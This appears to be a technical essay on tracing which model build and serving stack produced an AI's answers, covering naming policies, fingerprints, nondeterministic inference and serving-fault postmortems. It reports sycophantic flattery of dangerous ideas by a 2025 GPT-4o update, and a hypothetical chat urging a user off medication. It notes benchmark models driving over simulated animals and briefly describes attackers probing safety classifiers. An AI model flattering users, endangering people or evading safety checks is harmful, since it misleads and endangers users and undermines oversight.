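On 500 tasks, a score of 57% has a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. An evaluator who expected 60% would probably attribute the shortfall to chance, since it is less than one and a half standard errors. The evaluator would then publish "57%, plus or minus 2.2", which is correct for the mixture of the two builds but not for either build alone.

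Running more tasks helps, but the mixture makes the difference harder to detect. If the evaluator could test each build separately, about 390 tasks per build would give an 80% chance of telling the 60% build from the 50% build at the usual significance threshold. An 80% chance of telling the 57% mixture from the pure 60% build would require about 4,200 tasks for each, roughly eleven times as many.

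Labelling each answer with the build that produced it solves most of the problem without extra tasks. The evaluator can sort the 500 results into about 350 from the first build and 150 from the second, and report on the first build alone with a standard error of 2.6 points. The 150 are too few for a precise score, but they show that a second build was involved. This calculation assumes that the service assigns tasks to builds at random. If a safety classifier sends the riskiest tasks to a fallback model, the two groups contain different kinds of task and the evaluator cannot compare their scores directly, although the labels still show which build handled each task.

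### The model that grades the answers

Many evaluations use a second model to grade the first model's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. In ExploitGym, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, agents must exploit known weaknesses in real software. A program can check whether the agent gained control, and a language model judges whether it did so through the assigned weakness. The score depends on the builds of both models, so a change in the grader can change the score even when the tested model stays the same.

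The hate-speech experiment by Evertz and colleagues suggests how large this effect could be, because detecting hateful posts is a typical task for a grader. The two snapshots caught 82% and 41% of the hateful posts, and GPT-4.1 caught 62%. If a chatbot under test wrote 100 hateful answers and the graders caught them at the same rates, they would count 82, 41 and 62 of them, ignoring false alarms. A developer who switched from the first grader to the second between tests could report that hateful answers had fallen by half, even though the chatbot had not changed.

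The snapshots disagreed because they applied different standards for what counts as hateful. One hateful post in the test set crudely insulted unvaccinated people. The older GPT-4 snapshot classed it as hatred of a group, while GPT-4.1 classed it as merely toxic, on the grounds that it was insulting but did not incite violence or hatred. The snapshot that caught the fewest hateful posts also had the highest share of correct flags, at 96% compared with 87% for the older snapshot. Either standard is defensible, but scores can be compared over time only if they all use the same one.

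A new grader build can also break the software that reads its verdicts. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. The March version did so in 99.5% of cases, but the June version did so in only 0.5%, mainly because it began its answers with a capital letter. An evaluation program that looked for "[yes]" would have found almost none after the update, and might have counted every missing verdict as a failure by the tested model.

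Evaluators can separate the effects of changes in the model and in the grader if they keep the tested model's answers. They give last year's answers to this year's grader, and if the score changes, the grader accounts for at least part of any trend. This works only if they know which build originally graded those answers, so they need to identify the grader's build in the same way as the tested model's.

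### How often the version is missing

The review by Evertz and colleagues covered every paper centred on language models from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers from a team of fifteen read each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. They could not identify the models used in 53 of the 72 papers, and another 9 left part of the work unclear, so at most 10 were free of the problem. It was the most common of the nine pitfalls they looked for.

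They asked for a model ID, a snapshot or commit, and the numeric format where it applies. A paper could give a model's name and the month of the experiment and still fail. This standard is reasonable given the results above, since the name and month would not distinguish the two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama.

Mahmoudi and colleagues scanned 200 software projects, half from a GitHub search for recently updated Python programs with more than 20 stars and half from an earlier study. In 72 of the projects, the code requested a model by a movable name, and it did so 2,472 times, or about 34 times per project. The scan produced more alerts for this problem than for any of the other four it covered, although those affected about as many projects or slightly more. Developers seem to choose a name once and then copy it throughout the program. The problem should therefore be fairly easy to fix, because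 a team that keeps the model name in one central setting has to change it only once.

Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 692 projects with more than 171,000 files in *LLM Code Smells*. They found at least one of nine poor coding practices in 73.5% of the projects. That figure also covers problems such as missing time limits, so it is not the share of projects with unpinned models. They also checked 381 files by hand to measure how many problems their scanner missed. The scanner found 71.8% of the real cases, and 91.3% of its alerts were correct.

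If the earlier scanner missed a similar proportion, the true share of projects that request movable names is above 36%, though probably not far above, because a project that repeats the same name 34 times is hard to miss completely. The 36% measures how many projects depend on the provider not to change the model. Some of them may still know afterwards which model they used, since a program can save the served model identifier that comes back with each answer.

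### Findings that survive a change of build

Some researchers would reply that a useful finding should not depend on the exact build. If a method works only with gpt-4-0613, its success may be a quirk of that snapshot, and readers care about language models in general. AI as Normal Technology gave a reason to expect some stability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which the developer does not repeat. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly changes how the model behaves, so a test of capability should stay valid longer than a test of behaviour.

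A model's capabilities can change less between versions than its behaviour does. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's score changed by only about 2 points on visual puzzles and 4 on a medical exam, while the share of opinion questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. However, incident investigators usually want to explain behaviour. There is also less reason now to assume that capability results will hold for later versions. After the Mythos tests, AISI warned that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates of what frontier models can do.

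Researchers also often assume, without testing, that their findings are robust. Evertz and colleagues judged that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed extended results from particular models to others without enough evidence, or probably did. In their own experiment with the secret key, three snapshots of GPT-4o revealed the key in 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.2% of attempts, so it is fair to say that GPT-4o resisted these attacks across three builds. Two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. A claim that GPT-3.5 Turbo also resisted the attacks, based on the first snapshot alone, would have been wrong for the second.

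Both conclusions depend on knowing that the snapshots were different. If three research groups each report that "GPT-4o" resists an attack, they may have tested three builds or the same build three times, and only the first case is evidence of robustness. If a later group gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the first group made a mistake or the model changed without the original build's identifier. The identifier lets the later group repeat the test on that build, if it still exists. AI as Normal Technology pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months.

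## What hosted services reveal about the build behind a name

Customers of a hosted model cannot hash its files, so they have to rely on the provider's rules about what a name means and on the details returned with each response. The table lists some names an investigator might find in a log from autumn 2026 and shows whether the model behind each one can change.

| Name in the log | Can the model behind it change? |
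|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Yes, it points to the newest dated snapshot of that version |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | No, according to Anthropic |
| gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | No, according to OpenAI |
| gpt-6-astra | Probably not |
| chat-latest | Yes, regularly |
| gemini-3.5-flash | Not usually, according to Google |
| gemini-flash-latest | Yes, after two weeks' notice |
| A deployment on Microsoft Azure | It depends on the customer's settings |

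The first two names differ by one digit but follow different rules. Before the 4.6 generation, Anthropic put a snapshot date in every model ID, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and accepted the short form as an alias. It has since dropped the date, so the short form is now the ID itself. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer names route to the latest version. Cloud platforms also write the IDs differently. Google Cloud puts an @ before the date in the ID of Claude Haiku 4.5, and Amazon's Bedrock adds a prefix and a suffix, so a search across logs from several platforms has to include every form.

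OpenAI seems to have made a similar change. In its list of accepted model names, the latest dated snapshot is gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have no dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that performance and behaviour stay consistent, and lists only gpt-6-astra under "snapshots and aliases". OpenAI also calls this name the default snapshot, so it probably refers to a fixed version, but OpenAI does not say so explicitly, whereas Anthropic does.

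Other OpenAI names are meant to point to different models over time. Currently, gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, and chat-latest points to whatever ChatGPT uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. In June it pointed to the latest of ChatGPT's "Instant" models, but by August it pointed to the latest model for paying subscribers, so the kind of model behind the name may also have changed.

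Google makes a weaker promise about its fixed names, saying only that stable models "usually don't change", although it recommends them for most production apps. Its "latest" names move to each new release, which can be a stable, preview or experimental model. An agent that uses a "latest" name could therefore switch from a stable model to an experimental one with no change to its code and no warning except an email.

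On Azure, customers choose the name. They create a deployment, assign a model version to it, and send requests to the deployment's name. Microsoft offers three upgrade policies: the deployment moves to each new default version, moves only when its current version is retired, or never moves and stops working at retirement. According to Microsoft's *Working with models*, the second policy applies if the customer doesn't choose one, so the same name may later refer to a new version.

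Azure customers with reserved capacity can also switch an existing deployment to a different model without changing its name. Azure moves the traffic over 20 to 30 minutes. In Microsoft's example, a deployment called "gpt-4o-ptu-deployment" ends up running the smaller gpt-4o-mini. Customers can look up a deployment's current version at any time, but a lookup after an incident shows only what the deployment is running by then.

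Aggregators add another layer of names. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, has its own "latest" aliases. OpenRouter's *ModelAliasTarget* documents how to find the model behind an alias, with anthropic/claude-sonnet-4.5 as an example. That name has no date either, and the corresponding short name at Anthropic is itself an alias. OpenRouter's *Get a model by its slug* shows a catalogue entry with both an ID and a "canonical slug". The two are identical in its GPT-4 example, but for some models only the canonical slug includes a date, so it is worth logging both.

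Developers may have no control over the version even when the model runs on the user's own device. In *For Model Control & Metadata*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer confirmed that developers cannot pin an app to a version of Apple's on-device model, which changes with operating-system updates. The engineer recommended running evaluations to check whether an update has made an app's prompts less effective. An app can also log the operating-system version, which identifies the model indirectly as long as the model changes only with system updates.

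### The dispute over Claude Sonnet 5

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in September 2026, led to a disagreement over what Anthropic's newer model names identify. It had nine models each drive two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually used fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over the animal in 17.8% of its encounters. The team wanted to report which version of Sonnet 5 had done this, but concluded that "there is no build identifier to record".

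When the team checked Anthropic's model list on 15 August, they found dated identifiers only for older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and the models numbered 4.6 to 4.8 had only what the team called "bare aliases". When they requested claude-sonnet-5, the model field in the response gave the same alias. They concluded that a log shows which alias was requested but not which weights produced the response.

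According to Anthropic's documentation, claude-sonnet-5 is a fixed snapshot, not an alias, so the first reason is mistaken. The mistake is easy to make. In May 2026, the comparison table in Anthropic's *Models overview* listed claude-sonnet-4-6 in both the ID row and the alias row, and a note below the table explained that the name was a pinned snapshot.

The second reason is sound, but it applies equally to dated names. The date in the names of Anthropic's older models distinguishes a snapshot from an alias, but it doesn't let the customer check which weights ran. If Anthropic accidentally loaded the wrong weights behind claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, the response could still carry that name.

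Anthropic's promise is still useful. If Anthropic keeps it, claude-sonnet-5 identifies a single set of weights, and another team that requests the same ID next year will get those weights, as long as Anthropic still offers them. A digest would also identify the weights, and someone with access to the files could check it, but customers have to trust Anthropic about what an ID stands for.

Anthropic's promise also covers only the model's weights and configuration, so the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same ID. The main test went through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and Brazilek and colleagues list the backend for Sonnet 5 only as the "aggregator's choice", so their record doesn't show whether Anthropic or one of the cloud companies served the requests. The record identifies the weights if OpenRouter forwarded the requests correctly and Anthropic kept its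 promise, but it doesn't identify the serving stack.

The team had no identifier they could check, so they repeated the test to look for changes. On 9 September, six weeks after the first run, they used the same prompt and settings, and Sonnet 5 drove over the animal in 36 of 189 encounters (19.0%), compared with 36 of 202 (17.8%) before. They concluded that the model had not changed, but the results do not rule out a change. Even if every encounter were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 9.

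The repeat still helped by ruling out a large change, because Sonnet 5's score had fallen sharply in August. On 4 August the team had removed a short section of driving instructions from the benchmark's prompt, and in three mid-August runs Sonnet 5's rate was about 3%. Anyone who didn't know about the edit could have blamed an unannounced update to the model. The higher rate returned in September when the July prompt was used again, which points to the prompt as the cause.

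### OpenAI's system fingerprint

OpenAI used to offer something closer to a build number. In November 2023 it added a field called system_fingerprint to the responses of two models. Its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defines the field as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. OpenAI introduced it for customers who wanted repeatable answers. If they used the same seed and settings, the answers should mostly be identical as long as the fingerprint stayed the same, but might differ if it changed.

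OpenAI's own demonstration showed that a matching fingerprint did not guarantee matching answers. Five requests with the same seed and a temperature (the randomness setting) of zero all returned the fingerprint fp_772e8125bb, but only two of the five answers were the same. Five earlier requests, with no seed and a higher temperature, had also returned that fingerprint, although OpenAI said that the fingerprint changes when the customer changes the request settings.

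A developer then tried to use the field to track model updates, apparently in April 2024, and described the results in *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Older models and those that accept images returned no fingerprint at all. In 100 calls to gpt-4-turbo, the developer received four different fingerprints, which appeared 54, 32, 10 and 4 times. Setting a seed had made no difference in an earlier, smaller trial. At these rates, the chance that two calls return different fingerprints is

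1 − (0.54² + 0.32² + 0.10² + 0.04²) ≈ 59%,

assuming that the calls are independent. A customer who compared one fingerprint from before a suspected update with one from after it would therefore see a "change" more often than not, even if OpenAI had changed nothing. On 29 April the developer repeated the count for five snapshots, and every fingerprint was new. For one of these snapshots all 100 calls returned the same value, but another user reported a different value for it that day.

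Fingerprints are slightly more useful for tracking updates than the developer claimed in calling them "fairly useless". The alias gpt-4-turbo and the snapshot gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 returned the same set of fingerprints, which suggests that the same servers answered both. A customer who logs every call can also notice when a new set of fingerprints completely replaces the old one. However, the customer can't tell whether the weights changed, because a fingerprint covers the weights, infrastructure and configuration together.

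By September 2026, *Chat*, OpenAI's reference for chat requests, listed the field as deprecated and suggested no replacement. Azure's documentation still describes the field, and Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match.

### When a different model answers

The model name in a response is most useful when the service has substituted another model. OpenAI defines this field as the model used for the answer, and Google's *GenerateContentResponse* defines the equivalent field, modelVersion, in almost the same words. If the services follow these definitions, an answer from a substitute should carry the substitute's name. This happened for the Codex user who expected GPT-5.3-Codex and found a GPT-5.2 snapshot named in the log. Anthropic also reports which model answered after a fallback from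 Claude Fable 5, though sometimes only in the usage data.

Users of a finished product may see none of this unless they turn on detailed logging, as the Codex user did. Software between the service and the log can also lose information, and sometimes the service sends none. According to the *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*, a Google programming library fills in "unknown-model-version" if the server specifies no version. In Microsoft's sample response, from November 2023, the model field reads only "gpt-4", which could refer to any of several snapshots.

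The model name also doesn't show whether the service applied the requested settings. In one test, Brazilek and colleagues requested Sonnet 5 with medium reasoning, but the model ran with reasoning effectively off. They discovered this by counting its reasoning tokens, and excluded the run from their comparison. If they had logged only the requested setting, the record would have wrongly shown that Sonnet 5 used medium reasoning. Reasoning makes a large difference on this benchmark. With the same instructions to act morally, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over animals in 4.5% of encounters with reasoning on and 94.3% with it off.

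OpenAI does report what it used for one setting, the processing tier. Customers can request a tier, for example to get faster answers, and the response gives the tier OpenAI actually used, which may be different. A request for "fast" comes back labelled "priority", OpenAI's older name for the same tier, so an investigator who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had switched tiers.

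### Changes under a constant name

People who use a chatbot usually see only a product name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it had begun to flatter them and praise even bad or dangerous ideas. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April and finished for free users before paying ones. The name in ChatGPT stayed GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI later said that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

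Suppose a user saved a conversation from 29 April in which "GPT-4o" encouraged them to stop taking their medication. The name doesn't show which version wrote the answer, and neither does the date, because free and paying users could have had different versions that day. The user would have to ask OpenAI, which could answer only if it had recorded the version for each conversation. Developers who requested gpt-4o-2024-11-20 through the API had a better record, because OpenAI promised not to change that snapshot.

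OpenAI still updates models without renaming them. On 28 May 2026, for example, it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. An announcement helps, but it gives only a date, and the update may reach different users at different times.

Bug fixes can also change how a model behaves under the same API name. OpenAI released gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna on 22 September 2026. On 25 September, it fixed an image encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and it advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. It kept the same model names. An agent that operates a computer from screenshots could have misread a button on 24 September and read it correctly on 26 September, and its log would show the same model name for both. The changelog doesn't include the time of the fix, so a customer can't tell whether a request made on 25 September came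 before or after it.

### Reasons for withholding a build number

OpenAI could have given the repaired models a new build number and returned it with each answer. The number could be arbitrary, since customers would only need to see whether two answers had the same one. OpenAI could keep a private table linking each number to the exact files and software. Providers have some good reasons to keep details of their systems private, but most are weak objections to returning an arbitrary number.

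Trade secrets are one such reason. Competitors could learn a lot about a provider's costs and methods from a description of each build's numeric format, hardware and training history. They would learn little more from an arbitrary number than how often the provider changes something and how many versions run at once. OpenAI accepted that much disclosure when it introduced fingerprints. Forum users with hundreds of fingerprints could only guess whether the differences came from hardware, data centres or account tiers. Even a digest of secret weights would not reveal the weights, although someone with a stolen copy could use it to confirm what they had.

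The security objection is more serious. An attacker looking for ways around a safety classifier could see from a new number that the provider had replaced it, and could then look for servers still running the old version. But an attacker can already learn much of this by sending the same forbidden request every hour and watching for a different answer, so the number would mostly save them effort. A provider could reduce this advantage by leaving safety classifiers out of the number it shows customers and recording their versions privately. Customers would then know less about why an answer changed, but an investigator working with the provider could still find out.

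Providers also want to fix serious bugs immediately, and they should be able to do so without waiting for thousands of customers to approve a new version. With build numbers, a provider would have to give the repaired system a new number but could still shut down the faulty one. Some customers would probably complain about each new number or ask for the old version back. But customers already complain about changes they only suspect, and with a build number they could at least tell when nothing had changed.

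The practical difficulty is deciding what the number should cover. If it covered the whole serving stack, it could differ between consecutive requests, as the fingerprint did, because large services run several configurations at once. If it covered only the weights, it would have missed the image fix, unless that fix changed the weights. Two numbers would work better, one for the build and one for the release of the serving software. If only the software number changed, a customer would know that the provider was reporting a change in the serving stack and not in the weights, which the fingerprint could never show. The software number would still vary between servers during an update, but the customer could sort the answers by it.

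Customers would still have to trust the provider to assign the numbers honestly and correctly. A provider could reduce the need for trust by publishing a digest for each build number. Customers could not recompute the digest, but an auditor with access to the stored files could. The auditor would then notice if somebody had replaced the weights without changing the number, but would need other evidence that the servers had loaded those files.

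## Why the same weights can behave differently on a hosted service

Two customers who send the same prompt to a provider's servers can get different answers, even if an auditor has confirmed that the servers loaded exactly the right files. Rounding causes some of these differences even when everything works as intended. Others come from faults in the serving stack or from settings that each hosting company chooses. None of these causes changes the digest of the weights.

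### How one prompt can give two answers

The same prompt often gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the serving software always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The differences come from how computers add numbers.

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Take a format that keeps three digits, and add 1000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. So

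(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010.

Real formats keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale, and a model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example in which adding only eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Engineers often blamed the GPU for changing the order, because it runs many calculations at once and they may finish in any sequence. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. If a GPU repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit. The small programs that do a model's arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, almost always add in the same order when they receive the same input. On a shared server, however,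 the input includes other people's requests:

1. The server groups the requests that are waiting into a batch and processes them together, which is much faster than handling them one at a time.
2. Each kernel divides the batch among the GPU's cores. A large batch gives every core enough to do, so one core can compute a whole sum from start to finish.
3. A small batch would leave some cores idle. The kernel therefore splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial totals at the end, which changes the order of the additions.
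4. The totals now differ in their last digits, and so do the probabilities of the next token.
5. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, this can swap them. The model bases each new token on the text so far, so everything after the swap may differ too.

Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment, which no customer can see or control. The order can also change when the server splits a long prompt or reuses stored results for text it has already processed. Servers with other kinds of processor have the same problem.

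Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and let the model write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

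That difference is harmless, but a near-tie can also occur between two file names in a command. An agent's answers become part of its later prompts, so one early swap can change the course of a long task. A rerun that goes differently therefore does not prove that the weights changed, even at a temperature of zero.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

The remedy is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which Thinking Machines Lab calls batch-invariant. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, is the hardest to make batch-invariant. A typical kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces, depending on how busy the GPU is. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size at 256, so it always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels,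 all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

They were also slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, an ordinary server produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into optimising it, so it could probably be made faster. But a host with a similar slowdown would need about 60% more computing for the same traffic, and most customers have no use for identical answers.

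Operators who run open weights themselves can choose to accept that trade-off. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same kernels, for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Customers of hosted services have less choice. Cloudflare's *glm-5.2*, the documentation for a model the company began hosting in June 2026, says only that the system will "make a best effort to sample deterministically" if the customer sets a seed. Microsoft makes a similarly weak promise.

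Even a deterministic server may give a different answer after an upgrade, because a new GPU type or software version can add numbers in a different order. Replaying a run exactly therefore requires knowing the hardware and software versions as well as the build.

### The three faults in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem

Unlike rounding differences, faults in the serving stack tend to make answers worse, and they can be just as hard to detect from outside. The routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025 was one of three faults that overlapped for several weeks. The table gives the details from Anthropic's postmortem.

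| Fault | Models affected | Where | Period in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | 5 August to 16 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| | | Amazon Bedrock | 12 August to 18 September | 0.18% at the peak |
| | | Google's Vertex AI | 27 August to 16 September | Below 0.0004% |
| Wrong characters in answers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | Anthropic's own service | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
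| | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Most probable token lost | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own service | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

The wrong characters came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who wrote in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. It also caused obvious syntax errors in code.

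In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for the TPU sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for the TPU, sometimes converted part of the work to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could then disagree about which token was most probable, and that token was lost. Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A customer's chance of getting a bad answer could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

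Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a coding agent that makes a syntax error, sees the test fail and corrects the line still passes the task. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not reported, which made the bad answers hard to examine. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change in load balancing.

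All of these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders could not easily check them, but they show how much it helps an investigator to know the host. If an agent called Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own service on 30 August, any of the three faults might have affected its answers. Through Bedrock, only the routing error could have, and at most about one request in 550 was misrouted there. Knowing only the model's name would have helped little, since Sonnet 4 was exposed to more of the faults than any other model.

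### Later investigations

OpenAI also received many complaints about Codex that autumn. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that a team of engineers spent a week testing possible causes and found no single large one. When they ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware, some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. They also found a bug in the sampling code that could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, which OpenAI believes affected less than 0.25% of sessions. In one example the answer changed from English to Korean. Claude had switched to Thai in a similar way but for a different reason, so a strange symptom alone is poor evidence of which fault produced it.

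The engineers also compared the exact tokens that reached the model through versions of OpenAI's interface spanning several months. At some point the interface had started adding two line breaks around the description of the agent's tools. OpenAI concluded that this was harmless. Its software added the line breaks after the request had left the customer's machine, so customers' logs would not have contained them. Even a complete record of what a customer sends can therefore differ from the prompt the model receives.

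A fault in 2026 affected GLM-5 requests only when the servers were busy. The news item *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises a blog post by Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Users of GLM-5 in coding agents had reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters. Engineers could not reproduce these problems with ordinary tests, but when they imitated the live system and increased the load, 3 to 5 requests in every 10,000 went wrong.

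GLM-5's developers traced most of the trouble to the KV cache, where a server stores intermediate results for tokens it has already processed. The servers read prompts and wrote answers in separate stages. When a request ended early, the writing stage could give its cache slot to another request while the reading stage was still sending data to that slot. The new request then continued from corrupted intermediate results, although its weights and prompt were correct. Replaying the prompt on a lightly loaded server would have produced a normal answer, which could have led someone to wrongly dismiss the customer's report.

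Such a fault is rare for a single request but less so for an agent. If 4 requests in 10,000 go wrong independently of one another, an agent that makes 500 requests has a chance of

1 − 0.9996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of getting at least one corrupted answer. The true figure would depend on the load, and perhaps on the length of the prompts.

Anthropic traced the Claude Code problems of spring 2026 to faults in the scaffold, not the servers, and published exact dates for each change. The lower default reasoning effort lasted from 4 March to 7 April, the bug that discarded reasoning from 26 March to 10 April, and the harmful line in the system prompt from 16 to 20 April. Someone with a dated log can therefore work out which of the three could have affected a session, or rule out all of them if it ran on 12 or 13 April, for example.

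Anthropic struggled to reproduce the reasoning bug because its engineers were not running the same setup as customers. Many staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and an internal experiment on the servers also interfered. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Customers' own logs provided useful evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match closely.

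Providers often release a change behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the change on for only some users. OpenAI removed more than 60 such flags during the Codex investigation and planned to remove another 80. Two customers with the same version of a product may therefore be running different code, so the provider's record of a request should include the flags that were on as well as the version number.

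### Companies that host the same open weights

The same open-weight model can perform differently on different systems. Anyone may host such a model, and customers often choose between the many companies offering a popular one on price and speed, assuming the answers will be equally good. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, by ndurner, reports security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in which the results on two systems sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more. One system was a consumer graphics card running the Transformers library, and the other was a data-centre GPU running vLLM, a popular serving program. Since both the hardware and the software differed, the comparison can't show which caused the gap.

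ndurner also passes on figures for two larger models, which compare other hosts with the official implementation. The worst host fell short by about 19 points for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus and 38 points for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These numbers are second-hand and measure similarity, so they don't mean that 38% of the answers were wrong. Still, rounding alone is unlikely to explain gaps of this size, since it should push scores up about as often as down.

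Bugs in the serving programs are a more likely cause. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, collected 17 real bugs in vLLM and SGLang that made answers worse without producing any error message. Their tool runs the faulty program alongside a trusted one and compares the intermediate results to find the component where they diverge. It identified the right component on the first attempt in 80% of cases, for about $30 each, and found four new bugs that the programs' developers confirmed. Depending on when it upgrades, a host may have a bug that its competitors have already fixed or one that they don't have yet, even though its weights have the same digest as theirs.

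Agents are especially sensitive to small formatting errors. In *Malformed tool-call JSON*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of NVIDIA's GLM-5 service reported that tool calls sometimes arrived without their closing brace. The scaffold could not parse them, so the tools failed and the agent could get stuck retrying. The report doesn't establish whether the model left out the brace or the host's software lost it. An investigator would want to try the same prompt on another host before attributing the fault to the weights.

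### Numeric formats and context limits

Hosts also make deliberate choices that change a model's behaviour, most often to save memory. NVIDIA's instructions for serving GLM-5.2 use a 4-bit version of the weights on its newer B200 GPUs and an 8-bit version on the older H200. Two hosts could both follow these instructions, offer "GLM-5.2" and run different builds. Evertz and colleagues found in their secret-key experiment that the number of bits poorly predicts how the behaviour will change.

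Averaging many answers largely cancels out the effects of batch size, because batch sizes vary from request to request. Averaging does not remove any tendency introduced by quantising, because a quantised model uses the same altered weights every time.

A digest of the model files can't show whether a host has quantised the KV cache, because the server creates the cache at run time and the files don't contain it. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* says that the company quantises the cache for Kimi and GLM models and also compresses their weights. NVIDIA's setups for GLM-5.2 all use an 8-bit cache. A record can include this setting only if it comes from the host's configuration.

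The length of text a host accepts can also affect an agent's behaviour. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 supports a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but Cloudflare launched it with a limit of 262,144. NVIDIA's instructions allow about 500,000 tokens on the B200 and 250,000 on the H200.

When an agent reaches the context limit, its scaffold usually performs compaction, asking the model to summarise the conversation and then continuing from the summary. OpenAI found in its Codex investigation that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session increased. A task that needs 600,000 tokens of context would fit within GLM-5.2's full window but force at least two compactions at Cloudflare's launch limit. If the agent then forgot an instruction from early in the task, the host's limit would partly explain the failure, even though the weights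 were the same.

### Identifying the serving stack in a record

The record therefore needs a serving version as well as a weights digest. Operators who run the model themselves can record, as the serving version, the name and version of the serving program, the GPU type, the numeric format of the KV cache, the context limit, and whether deterministic mode was on. They can hash the configuration file and container image in the same way as the model files, so that a single value stands for most of these settings.

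Customers of a hosted service rarely learn which serving version handled a request, so they have to record the host, region, time and request ID, which the provider needs to look it up.

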